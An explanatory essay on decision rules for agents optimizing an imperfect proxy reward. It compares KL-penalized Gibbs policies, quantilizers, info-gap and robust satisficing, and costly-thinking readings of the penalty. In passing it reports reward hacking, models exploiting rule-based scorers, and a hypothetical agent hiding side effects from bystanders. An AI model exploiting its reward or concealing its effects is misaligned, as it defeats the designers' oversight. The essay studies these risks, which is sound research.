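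Suppose, though, that exp(U/τ) were a likelihood, and that b gave the prior probability that each action is the one right answer. At τ = 2 the agent would believe that C is right with probability 0.30. It would be right 30% of the time if it always took C, but only 27% of the time if it sampled from its posterior, as the Gibbs rule does, so even on this reading it should pick the most probable action.

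A Bayesian posterior and a KL-penalized policy also respond differently to more data. If 100 raters each supplied independent evidence of exp(U/τ), Bayes' rule would multiply these factors and the posterior would put almost all its weight on D, but a KL-penalized policy with a fixed τ would not change. The policy's closest Bayesian counterpart is the coarsened posterior, which for large samples becomes the prior times exp(−α·distance), with α fixed. A fixed τ therefore resembles a belief that the data can never be more than approximately right. But a coarsened posterior is still a belief about the world, so the agent must still choose an action.

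### A weaker update still leaves a best action

The earlier shrinkage example, in which D had only one noisy rating, shows how tempering affects a choice. Tempering multiplies the weight of every rating by η, which is the same as multiplying the error variance by 1/η. The table gives each action's posterior mean.

| η | A | B | C | D | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.03 | C |
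| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.29 | C |
| 10 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.81 | 2.00 | D |

An agent that trusts its ratings less estimates each action's value to be closer to the prior mean. It might then prefer an outside option, such as asking a person for help, but among the four actions it still takes C every time. The choice changes to D only when η exceeds about 8.4, and no η makes randomizing better than taking the best action. As η approaches 0, the agent becomes indifferent among the four actions, whereas a KL-penalized agent with a very large τ imitates b. For an agent that distrusts its ratings to imitate b, the designers would have to add a prior belief that the actions people usually take are better.

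McAlinn and Takanashi reach the same conclusion in general. Expected utility never favours randomizing, so a spread-out decision posterior needs preferences that are not linear in the probabilities. They then ask which preferences lead to the exponential formula. Their axioms include batching coherence, as in Bissiri and colleagues' argument, and separability, which requires that unrelated problems not affect each other's solutions. Among a broad class of penalties, only KL satisfies separability. The chi-squared penalty fails because the divergence for two independent problems combined is not the sum of their separate divergences.

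This gives designers a reason to prefer KL if they are going to use a penalty. It doesn't show that they need one, because McAlinn and Takanashi assume that the agent trades expected loss against a penalty for leaving a baseline. Read literally, one of their axioms rules out this trade-off, because it implies that a rule with lower expected loss is always at least as good. The axiom makes sense only for rules equally far from the baseline.

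Korbak and colleagues have a different reason for wanting a spread-out policy. They want a language model to produce varied, fluent text, so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, they wouldn't want the model to produce only the single best text. The expected-utility argument against randomizing doesn't apply to this preference because it concerns the whole distribution. But the preference has nothing to do with errors in the proxy, and the argument for it is weaker for tasks such as translation, where they acknowledge a case for caring only about the best output. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

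## Satisficing and info-gap theory: aiming for enough

An agent that tempers its beliefs still takes whichever action looks best to it. In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon observed that people often choose differently. They decide what would be good enough, look until they find an option that provides it, and then stop. He called this satisficing. In his view, people satisfice because their capacity to think is limited, and someone without that limit should still maximize.

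Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision*, argue that satisficing can be the right standard even for someone with unlimited capacity, because in many decisions nobody has the information to assign probabilities. Their main example is a student choosing a college for its field biology. If one college has three relevant biologists and another has one, the first can lose more of them and still be satisfactory. The student can see this without estimating the probability that anyone will leave. Similarly, a person who wants $1 million at retirement can look for the investments that reach it under the widest range of conditions. Schwartz and colleagues concede that such a person is still maximizing something, namely confidence in a good enough outcome. (A later section asks whether satisficers turn into maximizers.)

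### The largest error a requirement survives

Ben-Haim's info-gap theory makes this precise. The agent fixes a required outcome and considers a set of possibilities around its best estimate of the facts. The set grows as the allowed error grows. An action's robustness is the largest error at which its outcome meets the requirement under every possibility in the set, and the agent takes the most robust action.

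In the four-action example, let the designers require an average true value of at least T. Taylor's assumptions about the proxy still hold, except that the designers no longer claim to know k, its average overestimate under b. Her guarantee for a rule p is E_p[U] − R·k, where R is the largest ratio p/b, so p meets the requirement for every k up to

(E_p[U] − T) / R.

| Requirement T | k tolerated by the 0.5-quantilizer | k tolerated by the 0.2-quantilizer | k tolerated by plain maximization |
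|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.055 |
| 1.5 | none | 0.14 | 0.045 |
| 1.9 | none | 0.06 | 0.041 |
| 4 | none | none | 0.02 |

A requirement between 0 and 1 selects the 0.5-quantilizer, one between 1 and 2 selects the 0.2-quantilizer, and anything higher selects plain maximization. Maximin selects the same three rules as k varies, but it requires the designers to specify how wrong the proxy could be rather than what they need.

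A modest requirement therefore makes the agent soft, while an ambitious one makes it take D every time. At T = 4 the agent succeeds only if the proxy overrates D by no more than 2. At T = 6 it can't tolerate any overrating. Ben-Haim proves in general that an action has zero robustness if the agent requires as much as its best estimate predicts.

### Preferences that reverse with the requirement

Suppose the agent must either always take C or always take D. C tolerates a k of up to 0.19·(2 − T), and D tolerates up to 0.01·(6 − T). At T = 1.5 these limits are 0.095 and 0.045, so the agent prefers C. At T = 1.9 they are 0.019 and 0.041, so it prefers D. The preference reverses at about T = 1.78, although the scores and b stay the same.

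In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet*, Ben-Haim considers an animal with one hour left to find food. Its present site yields 1 unit of energy per hour for certain. Another site has an estimated yield of 1.1, with an error of roughly 0.1 that could be much larger. The animal can move after 0.1 hours or after 0.4 hours. If it needs 0.9 units to survive the night, it can tolerate an error of 0.27 by moving late and 0.21 by moving early. If it needs 1.05 units, it can tolerate an error of 0.017 by moving late and 0.044 by moving early, so it should move early. The better choice changes when the animal needs exactly 1 unit, the amount it could get by staying put.

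If the animal can move at any time, it should never move if it needs 1 or less and should move at once if it needs more. Splitting the hour between the sites is never the most robust plan, so info-gap reasoning doesn't favour compromise as such.

### When robustness tracks the probability of success

An agent that maximized its probability of meeting a requirement could also reverse its preference between actions as the requirement rose. Ben-Haim's proxy theorems give conditions under which the most robust action is also the most likely to succeed. If one of them applies, the agent can maximize its probability of success by choosing the most robust action, without knowing any probabilities.

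The foraging example shows why this is possible. If the animal moves after t hours and the other site really yields g per hour, it collects t + (1 − t)·g. It survives if g is at least (T − t)/(1 − t). If it needs T = 0.9, that threshold is 0.83 if it moves late and 0.89 if it moves early. Whatever the probability distribution for g, g is at least as likely to reach the lower threshold, which is also further below the estimate, so the two rankings agree.

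The simplest theorem has four main conditions:

- The outcome depends on a single uncertain number.
- For any given action, the outcome only improves or only worsens as that number increases.
- The sets of possibilities grow continuously around the estimate.
- Neither these sets nor the true probability distribution depends on the action.

Ben-Haim's more general theorem replaces the last condition with coherence, which roughly means that when a change of action shifts the probability distribution, the sets must shift in a corresponding way. Coherence is necessary and sufficient, given the other conditions. Ben-Haim notes that without such conditions, a more robust action can be less likely to succeed.

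Proxy rewards usually violate them, because each action has its own error and the choice of rule determines which errors matter. Suppose the designers require 1.95 in the four-action example. The 0.2-quantilizer is the most robust rule, tolerating a k of 0.05. But if there is an even chance that D is a worthless exploit, and every score is right otherwise, the quantilizer meets the requirement only half the time, because it averages 1.9 when D is worthless. Always taking C gives 2 in both cases, though it tolerates a k of only about 0.01.

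Ben-Haim asks how an agent could choose a coherent model without knowing the probabilities, and his answer is natural selection. Animals and firms with coherent models survive more often, even if they don't know why. This doesn't help designers who must get an agent right before it has a long record of failures.

### An info-gap reading of the optimizer's curse

In his lecture notes, Ben-Haim applies the theory to options with noisy estimates. If option i has an estimate Uᵢ and an error scale sᵢ, and the true value may differ from the estimate by up to h·sᵢ, its robustness is

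(Uᵢ − T) / sᵢ.

The numerator is the largest shortfall from the estimated reward that the agent can accept, and the denominator converts that shortfall into units of error. Unlike Smith and Winkler's agent, Ben-Haim's does not adjust its estimates and requires less than the estimated reward.

The notes show that this ranking matches the ranking by probability of success if, for instance, each true value is normally distributed around its estimate with a standard deviation proportional to sᵢ. The agent needn't know the constant. But this assumes that, given the estimates, the true values equal them on average, and the optimizer's curse gives the agent reason to doubt that.

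Info-gap robustness can favour the option that is less likely to meet the requirement. In the earlier shrinkage example, the noisy option has an estimate of 3 and an error scale of 2, and the reliable option has an estimate of 1 and an error scale of 0.5. The noisy option is more robust for any requirement above 1/3. But under that example's prior, which has mean 0 and variance 1, it is more likely to succeed only for requirements above 1. At a requirement of 0.5, an info-gap agent would choose the noisy option and succeed 54% of the time, when the reliable option would succeed 75% of the time.

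Ben-Haim also lets the agent randomize over options. As with the Gibbs rule, this can help only if large errors on some options leave less room for errors on others, as they do in one of his models. For example, if two options each have an estimate of 3 and an independent error scale of 1, and the requirement is 2, an even mixture tolerates 1.41 units of error, while either option alone tolerates 1.

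Info-gap theory's counterpart to robustness is opportuneness, which is based on the smallest error that would make a windfall possible. For a windfall of 5, the noisy option needs an error of only 1 unit, while the reliable option needs 8. An agent that seeks opportuneness therefore favours badly measured options rather than staying near familiar behaviour.

### Is info-gap robustness only a local worst case?

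The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued for years that info-gap theory is neither new nor suited to severe uncertainty. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* he shows that its robustness model is a simple case of Abraham Wald's maximin criterion. Suppose the agent chooses both an action and a size of error, and its payoff is that size if the requirement holds for every error up to that size, and zero otherwise. The best worst-case payoff is then the robustness of the most robust action.

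Sniedovich also identifies the model with the radius of stability, a measure from about 1960 that he argues is meant for small disturbances around a trusted value. Suppose one action meets its requirement for errors up to 3 and fails for all larger ones, while another fails only for errors between 2 and 2.1. Info-gap theory ranks the first action higher, even if errors could be as large as 100. This ranking is sensible if the estimate is good, but info-gap theorists recommend the method for cases where the estimate may be very bad.

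Ben-Haim agrees that an observer can always describe a robust-satisficing choice as a maximin choice, and vice versa, by picking a suitable error size or requirement. But he argues that the two criteria require different information from the agent, and that an agent may know what it needs better than it knows how wrong its model is. The criteria can also recommend different actions to the same agent. If the designers believe that k is 0.1 but need 4, maximin recommends the 0.2-quantilizer, which has a proxy score of only 2.2 and so is sure to fail. Info-gap theory recommends D, which might succeed but could be worth as little as −4.

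The proxy theorems partly address the locality objection. In the foraging example, the survival thresholds don't depend on the estimate of 1.1, so a bad estimate doesn't change the ranking of the two plans as long as both have positive robustness. This holds because a single number determines the outcome and a higher value is always better. The theorems don't cover an action that fails only between 2 and 2.1, because a higher value isn't always better for that action.

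Designers who learn that a rule tolerates a k of 0.14 still have to judge whether the real k is likely to be smaller, which is the kind of judgement the theory was supposed to spare them. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), object that users of the theory appeal to plausibility in an ad hoc way that contradicts its core premise. In *Tough enough*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a similar worry that robust satisficing in long-term policy analysis may seem reasonable only because people implicitly assume probabilities. They also ask why an agent that values robustness should satisfice when it could optimize and treat robustness as one of its considerations.

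### Letting the shortfall grow in proportion

Operations researchers have developed a related rule that gives some protection against errors of any size. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, have the decision-maker set a target T for expected reward, somewhat below the best that the data seem to allow. An action has fragility F if, for every probability distribution P that might be true,

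expected reward under P ≥ T − F·(distance from P to the data's distribution).

The agent takes the action with the smallest F. This action reaches the target if the data are accurate, and otherwise its shortfall grows at most in proportion to the inaccuracy.

Robust optimization, by contrast, does not account for anything outside its uncertainty set. Long and colleagues illustrate this with a stock-ordering problem. Suppose ten shops might each need up to 10 units, and the forecast is zero demand. Units cost 1 each in advance and 2 each in an emergency. If the uncertainty set allows a total demand of up to 10, robust optimization orders nothing, because the demand might all fall on the shops with the least stock. With a cost target of 20, robust satisficing orders 2 units for each shop. This costs 20 if the forecast is right and 180 if every shop needs 10 units, in which case ordering nothing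 would cost 200.

If the distance is KL divergence, the condition on F is the formula for Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, with F in place of their θ, so the target determines how cautious the agent is. In the earlier choice between a sure 0.9 and a gamble paying 3 or −1 at even odds, a target of 0.5 favours the sure option, which has a fragility of 0 compared with 3.8 for the gamble. A target of 0.95 rules out the sure option, and the agent takes the gamble at a fragility of 40. Long and colleagues mostly use the Wasserstein distance, which also covers outcomes absent from the data.

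The same idea applies to a proxy reward if we treat the true rewards as uncertain and measure their distance from U by the average size of the error under b. The fragility of a rule p is then the largest value of p/b, so the least fragile rule that reaches the target is a quantilizer. For T = 1.5 this is the 0.48-quantilizer, whereas info-gap theory selects the 0.2-quantilizer.

| Average error k under b | Guaranteed value, info-gap choice (q = 0.2) | Guaranteed value, least fragile rule (q = 0.48) |
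|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| 0.14 | 1.50 | 1.21 |
| 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.46 |

The info-gap choice guarantees 1.5 up to k = 0.14 and then deteriorates quickly. The least fragile rule falls below 1.5 with any error, but loses much less when the error is large. The contrast is sharper at T = 4, where info-gap theory always selects D and the least fragile rule selects C and D half the time each. Under the least fragile rule, the agent becomes a plain maximizer only if the target equals the highest score.

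### Tests and later uses

Long and colleagues tested their rule on portfolios of ten simulated stocks. With the distance they use, a portfolio's fragility is its largest holding in any one stock, so the rule spreads the money as evenly as the target allows. In one test, the investor had 30 observations of returns and tried to keep the average loss on the worst 5% of days below 10% of the capital. A portfolio optimized on the data alone lost 25% on such days in new data. At the same average return on new data, robust satisficing often had smaller losses on the worst days than robust optimization. With 300 observations, it still did better under tight loss limits, but the two methods performed similarly under a loose one.

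These comparisons cover every target and every size of uncertainty set, so they don't show how well an investor who had to choose a target in advance would do. Evidence from supervised learning comes closer to showing this. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021), by Melvyn Sim and colleagues, reports that robust satisficing generally beat robust optimization on well-known data sets when the target and the size of the uncertainty set were chosen by cross-validation.

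*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) cites two extensions of the rule to agents that act or learn step by step: *Robust satisficing MDPs*, which covers the decision processes used in reinforcement learning, and *Robust Bayesian satisficing*. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) applies the rule to a seller who has only an estimated distribution of what buyers will pay. It shows that the least fragile way of selling meets the revenue target exactly, and that raising the target always increases fragility.

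### Choosing the target

Both theories leave the target to the designers. Ben-Haim's animal has a natural target, because it dies if it collects too little energy. Most agents that optimize a proxy reward have no such threshold.

Long and colleagues suggest setting the target as a proportion of the best result that seems achievable on the data. Sim, Tang and colleagues (2025) set it relative to what an agent would expect if it optimized its predictions directly. Relative targets suit problems in which the main error is sampling noise, but they are dangerous when an agent can exploit the proxy. In the four-action example, a target of a quarter of the highest score is 1.5, and the info-gap choice is the 0.2-quantilizer. If an exploit raised D's score from 6 to 60, the target would rise to 15, and the agent would take D every time. With the target fixed at 1.5, it would still use the 0.2-quantilizer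 and take D one time in twenty.

Cross-validation avoids this problem only if the designers can check true values, not just proxy scores. If they can check them for ordinary behaviour, they could measure the average V under b and set the target slightly higher, so that no inflated score for D can raise it. For example, if the average is 0.74 and they require 10% more, the target is about 0.81. Info-gap theory then selects the 0.5-quantilizer, which tolerates a k of 0.33.

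## Costly thinking or an unreliable proxy: two readings of one formula

Simon's satisficers stop early because they can't examine every option, not because they doubt what they want. The same premise leads to the Gibbs rule. Suppose U = V for every action, but finding a good action takes effort, which grows as the agent moves away from b. The agent should then maximize the same KL-penalized objective as before, where τ now sets how much each unit of thinking counts against utility.

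For a given U, b and τ, this costly-thinking reading produces the same policy as the unreliable-proxy reading, in which the penalty guards against errors in U. The two readings imply different rules for when τ should change.

### Why thinking might cost a KL divergence

Ortega and Braun begin with a molecule moving freely in a box. Confining it to a fraction p of the volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to log(1/p). They treat a decision as the same kind of change, from a broad distribution over actions to a narrower one. The work per unit of information differs between devices, and turning a train around takes more work than moving a molecule, so the physics doesn't determine what τ designers should use.

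They also derive the logarithm without physics, from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing the possibilities down to some event. The assumptions are that the cost depends only on the event's probability p, that costs add up when the agent narrows in stages, and that less probable events cost more. Only a multiple of −log p satisfies all three.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, connect this cost to search. An agent that draws from b until it hits a target that has probability p under b needs 1/p draws on average, and the cost is proportional to the logarithm of 1/p. The draw-and-keep procedure that reproduced the Gibbs rule earlier is such a search, and the table gives its cost in the four-action example.

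| τ | Probability of D | Expected draws | Log of expected draws | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 2.8 | 1.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 11.7 | 2.46 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 59.7 | 4.09 | 2.21 |
| near 0 | 1 | 100 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The number of draws depends on how rare good actions are under b, not on how many actions there are.

The KL divergence is only part of the search cost. The rest is the average shortfall from the top score, divided by τ. Ortega and colleagues account for this by defining an action's utility as a constant minus the cost of reaching the target once that action has come up. This makes the derivation consistent, but a designer's U usually comes from ratings or test results, which don't measure how hard an action is to find.

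The logarithm is also questionable as a measure of computing time. A target that is one in 10,000 has twice the information cost of a target that is one in 100, but takes 100 times as many draws to find. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how their information cost relates to time and memory.

An agent could instead keep drawing actions, lose a fixed amount of its payoff for each draw, and keep the best action it finds. In Ortega and Braun's example, the agent draws numbers from 1 to 10, and the high numbers are rare. If it loses 0.02 per draw, it does best with about 35 draws. In the four-action example, an agent that loses 0.1 per draw should draw 6 times, and it gets D 6% of the time. At 0.02 it should draw 69 times and gets D half the time, and at 0.001 it should draw 368 times and gets D 98% of the time.

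The best of many draws provably has nearly the same distribution as a Gibbs rule whose 1/τ equals the number of draws. But the bound on the difference between the two distributions is tight only when the number of draws is large, and then both rules almost always choose the best action.

Ortega and colleagues argue that working out the best trade-off between utility and effort would be harder than the original problem and would itself take effort, which would create another trade-off, and so on without end. Their agent instead searches until its resources run out, and the trade-off is an outside observer's description of the result. This also explains why the agent's choices are random, which the arguments from expected value could not. The agent takes the first acceptable action its search finds, and identifying the most probable action under the Gibbs rule would take more thinking than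 its resources allow.

### Rational inattention

The economist Christopher Sims proposed a related theory, rational inattention, in which people leave information unused because processing it takes effort. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, apply it to an agent choosing from a list of actions with unknown payoffs v. The agent has a prior over v and can choose any signal about v, but it loses τ in payoff for each unit by which the signal is expected to reduce its uncertainty, measured by entropy. This loss is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the agent has to ask. After seeing the signal, the agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

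Their result follows in three steps:

1. The agent should never buy two signals that lead to the same action, because it would pay for a distinction it doesn't use. The information it buys therefore equals the information its action carries about v. This is the average over v of KL(P(·|v)‖P⁰), where P(a|v) is the probability of choosing a when the payoffs are v, and P⁰(a) is the overall probability of choosing a.
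2. For a given P⁰, the agent faces a separate KL-penalized problem for each v, with P⁰ as the base distribution. The solution is P(a|v) ∝ P⁰(a)·exp(v(a)/τ), which is the Gibbs rule. Economists call it a logit rule.
3. The agent's own choice of questions determines P⁰. The best P⁰ maximizes the average over v of τ·log Σ P⁰(a)·exp(v(a)/τ).

For example, suppose a train has a payoff of 0.7, and a bus has a payoff of 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal probability. At τ = 1 the agent learns nothing about the bus and always takes the train. At τ = 0.5 it takes the bus 10% of the time when the bus is fast and 1% when it is slow. At τ = 0.1 it does so 95% and 0.1% of the time. The base probability of the bus, which is its overall share of trips, therefore rises from 0% to 6% to 47% as τ falls. So τ changes the base distribution as well as the weight on the payoffs.

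An endogenous base also handles duplicates sensibly. If someone adds a second bus that the agent knows is as fast as the first, the agent ignores it, whereas under a Gibbs rule with a uniform base over vehicles, the agent would take buses more often.

Rational inattention doesn't conflict with expected-utility theory, because the agent always takes the best action given its signal. Its choices look random only to someone who knows the payoffs, because the signal is noisy.

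The KL divergence has a third meaning in KL control, a method from Emanuel Todorov's work in 2006. The agent steers a system by changing the probabilities of its next state, and the control cost is the KL divergence of these probabilities from those the system would follow if left alone. The base distribution is therefore a property of the system. Faster computers would not reduce the control cost because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, the randomness comes from the system's own dynamics, not from limits on the agent's thinking.

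### What each reading recommends

In the four-action example, the scores are already listed and D has the highest, so searching for it by drawing randomly from b would be pointless. The costly-thinking reading therefore gives no reason for softness here, but the unreliable-proxy reading still does.

| Change or question | Costly thinking | Unreliable proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Computing gets cheaper | Lower τ | Keep τ |
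| The proxy's errors halve | No change, since U is already right | Halve τ |
| All rewards double, and any errors with them | Keep τ, which makes the agent optimize harder | Double τ, which keeps the same policy |
| Someone names the top-scoring action for free | Take it | Stay cautious |
| Best base distribution | The agent's own average behaviour | Behaviour for which designers have checked U |
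| A higher τ | Leaves the agent worse off | May protect the designers |

At τ = 2, doubling all the scores raises the probability of D from 0.12 to 0.60. If τ measures the effort that thinking takes, this is correct, because a larger prize justifies a longer search. If τ instead reflects the size of the proxy's errors, and those have doubled too, leaving τ at 2 makes the agent reckless just because the units changed. Matějka and McKay note that an earlier version of Sims's theory gives the agent a fixed information capacity instead of a fixed τ. Such an agent doesn't think harder when the stakes rise, so a fixed cap on KL would leave its policy unchanged.

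The two readings also imply different base distributions. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors* (2018), the best base for an agent with limited resources is the average of its policies across situations. In a single situation that repeats, this average is the policy itself, so the KL cost disappears and the agent always takes D. That makes sense if the agent has already done the work of finding D. But if designers who distrust the proxy keep τ at 2 and reset b to the current policy after each round of training, the probability of D rises from 0.12 after one round to 0.60 after two and 0.99 after four, so the penalty gives them very little protection.

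Raising τ from 1 to 2 lowers the best penalized score from 1.91 to 1.08, which is simply a loss if the penalty represents the effort of thinking. But if D is really worth 0, the same change raises the true value guaranteed by the earlier exponential-moment bound from 0.30 to 0.73, so a designer who distrusts the proxy may want a high τ.

### Why language-model developers penalize KL

Researchers who study KL-penalized training of language models mostly justify the penalty with reasons that fit the unreliable-proxy reading. Laidlaw and colleagues use penalties to prevent reward hacking. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent may turn uncertainty about its reward into a penalty, and consider this particularly relevant to learning from human preferences. Korbak and colleagues give a reason that fits neither reading, which is that they want varied, fluent text even when the reward is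 perfect.

The amount of computation doesn't fit the costly-thinking reading either. A trained model uses the same amount of computation to write an answer whether its KL from b is 1 nat or 20. During training, the penalty adds computation, because the developers also have to run the base model. Ackermann and colleagues report that some developers have dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards because it slows training. If the penalty represented the computation used, these developers would have no reason to remove it for one kind of reward and keep it for another. Trust in the rules would be a reason, but the reason they give is speed, and METR's examples show that models exploit rule-based scorers too.

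Best-of-n sampling is a practical example of costly thinking. Its KL divergence from b is about log n − 1 for large n, so developers who keep n small to save money get a soft optimizer as a side effect. If they were relying on that softness to protect them from the proxy's errors, they would lose it as computing became cheaper and they raised n.

### Whether a shared formula settles anything

Some papers present the two readings as one theory. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) rewrites the costly-thinking objective as a game against an imaginary opponent, and Brekelmans and colleagues extend this to other penalties and to repeated decisions. Ortega and colleagues argue that one formula covers problems too large to solve as well as models the agent doesn't trust.

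The mathematics is right, but the equivalence holds for a fixed U, b and τ. It doesn't determine how τ should change when computers get faster or ratings improve, and the two readings give different advice about that. Ortega and colleagues remark in a footnote that one can always construct an objective that a given policy optimizes, so calling a policy optimal means little without a reason for the objective. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) makes a similar point about active inference, a theory with a formally related objective, and says the two have "conceptually different interpretations".

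The agent's choices in one setting don't settle the matter either. Daniel McFadden showed in 1974 that the logit rule also arises when an agent always picks the highest of its evaluations but each evaluation contains random noise of a particular kind. In that case the softness is a mistake, and the agent would do better without it. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a given prior and a suitable measure of information cost, an inattentive agent can reproduce the choices of any model with additive noise of this kind. To tell the mechanisms apart, one has to change the information cost or the quality of the proxy and see whether the behaviour changes.

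Even the unified theory separates limits on thinking from distrust when an agent plans ahead. Ortega and colleagues represent a plan as a tree and give each point in it its own parameter. The parameter is positive where the agent chooses, and its size reflects how much thinking the agent can do. It is negative where the agent distrusts its model of what the world will do, which makes the agent expect worse outcomes than the model predicts. They use this distrust to explain why many people would rather bet on a box known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls than on one with unknown numbers, whichever colour wins.

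Thinking can be costly for the agent while the designers also distrust the proxy. If both penalties are proportional to KL from the same b, their weights add up. Suppose the total is 2 and the price of computing halves. If all of the 2 was for thinking, the new weight is 1 and the agent should take D 60% of the time. If half of it was for thinking, the new weight is 1.5 and the agent should take D 23% of the time. If none of it was, the weight stays at 2 and the agent should still take D 12% of the time. Designers who found the 2 by trial and error don't know which case applies.

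## A rational decision rule or a substitute for unmodelled uncertainty?

Designers who settled on τ = 2 by trial and error have a rule that works but don't know why it works. On one view, the softness is a stopgap for beliefs about the proxy that the designers ought to write down, after which the agent should maximize. On the opposing, principled view, an agent smaller than its world can never write down everything that matters, so any sensible decision rule for it should limit optimization.

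### The prior behind a randomized rule

A theorem in statistics supports the stopgap view. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that under weak conditions, for every decision procedure there is one that is optimal for some prior and does at least as well in every possible state of the world. Wikipedia's *Complete class theorem* gives Thomas Ferguson's version for finitely many states, in which every undominated rule is optimal for some prior.

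The earlier choice between Safe, which always pays 1, and Risky, which pays 3 or −1, illustrates such a prior. Any rule that pays more than the half-and-half mixture in one state pays less in the other, so the mixture is undominated. But it is optimal only for a Bayesian who gives the proxy even odds of being right, and for that Bayesian Safe, Risky and the mixture all have an expected payoff of 1.

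A randomized rule is optimal under a prior only if all the actions it mixes have the same expected value under that prior, which makes the randomness unnecessary.

The same holds for the 0.2-quantilizer in the four-action example with k = 0.1. Suppose the whole error falls on either C or D. If it falls on C, then C is worth 1.47 and D is worth 6. If it falls on D, then C is worth 2 and D is worth −4.

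| Probability that the error is on D | Always C | Always D | 0.2-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.68 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| 43% | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 50% | 1.74 | 1.00 | 1.70 |

The quantilizer is optimal only at a probability of exactly 43%, and designers are unlikely to hold exactly that belief. The required probability also depends on D's score. If that score were 8 instead of 6, the required probability would be 62%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the scorer.

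The Gibbs rule needs an even odder prior, under which all four actions have the same expected true value, as they did under the replacement reward of 1.91. If the designers are certain that C is better than A, the Gibbs rule is dominated. At τ = 2 it chooses A 29% of the time, and moving that probability to C would do better in every state.

However, admissibility is a weak requirement where uncertainty is worst. In the setting that Montiel Olea and colleagues studied, where no amount of data reveals the better option, every rule is admissible. Wald's theorem then implies that a defensible rule behaves as if it had a prior, but it doesn't help designers find one.

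### An agent that can't list what it has missed

The theorem also compares rules only over a given set of states. If a trading agent's list of states leaves out market crashes, a rule can be undominated over that list and still ruin people. This is another form of the realizability problem, and the case for the principled view starts from it.

Taylor's assumption about k doesn't require such a list. Designers don't need to know every way trading could do harm to believe that human traders rarely do great harm. That belief is hard to express as a prior over named possibilities. If the designers are right about k, a cap on departures from human behaviour protects against causes of error that nobody has thought of.

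Decision theorists have long taken seriously the idea that a reasonable person may lack a single prior. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) survey this literature in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) describes what a principled rule would have to achieve. It calls the problem mild optimization, which means designing systems that don't optimize more than they have to. Changing the goal doesn't solve this problem. An agent told to make only 1,000 paperclips may use every available resource to make sure it has made 1,000 and its sensors are working. An agent with a penalty on side effects may put the same effort into keeping bystanders from noticing it.

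Taylor et al. point out that many existing systems optimize mildly only because they lack resources, and that nobody knows how to penalize excessive optimization in general because nobody knows how to measure it. They regard early stopping as an ad hoc way to limit optimization. They find quantilizers promising because a definite adversarial assumption justifies the rule, but they doubt that designers can easily find a base distribution where a random action is safe and an action from the top 1% solves the task.

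They also consider systems that know they are flawed and would therefore accept shutdown. Simple attempts to formalize this produce an agent that models the ways it could be flawed and optimizes for a mixture of these possibilities, which fails if the model of the flaws is itself flawed. An agent that handles all its doubts by modelling them faces the regress of priors again.

Demski has said he would like something closer to a theoretical solution to Goodhart's law, which would give the best tradeoff between alignment and capability. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* he finds it appealing that a quantilizer can safely optimize more as certainty about the true reward increases. He says this picture may be wrong, in which case he would like to understand why.

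The property he likes doesn't distinguish the two views, though, because the Bayesian agent in the shrinkage example also became bolder with evidence, switching from C to D after enough ratings of D. The Bayesian switches from one certain choice to another, while the quantilizer shifts probability between them. Demski's better argument for the quantilizer is that an adversary may be choosing the errors, in which case game theory often favours mixed strategies. He adds that this reasoning is more or less compatible with Bayesianism.

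### Changing course partway through

An agent that guards against the worst case can fail to follow its own plans. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when it reaches a later decision, it still wants to do what it originally judged best. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that people who dislike unknown odds fail this test in ways that are hard to defend as rational.

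In one of their examples, an urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Bet u pays 10 if the ball drawn is black or yellow, and bet d pays 10 if it is red or yellow. An agent that judges bets by their lowest expected value assigns 3.33 to u, since there may be no yellow balls, and 6.67 to d. If the agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it switches to u, because the lowest expected value of d falls to 0, since there may be no red balls, while that of u stays at 3.33. An agent that foresees this switch will prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow, even if the information is free.

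Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the agent isn't averse to information as such. If it could bind itself to a plan, it would never lose by learning more, because it could plan to ignore what it learned. It refuses the information because it could not stick to d after hearing it. In his account, theorists must at least partly give up one of three things they want: unrestricted attitudes to unknown odds, dynamic consistency, and choices that depend only on what can still happen.

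One remedy keeps the agent to its plan by discarding any beliefs in its set that would make it switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent then believes different things on the same evidence, depending on what it did earlier. Siniscalchi shares some of their concerns but regards this as a choice about which property to relax. He says theorists should accept such preferences if a person has reconsidered them and still holds them.

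That defence doesn't carry over well to machines, because designers choose an agent's preferences and need a reason for the choice. But designers can sometimes commit the system to a plan, which Siniscalchi's agent can't do.

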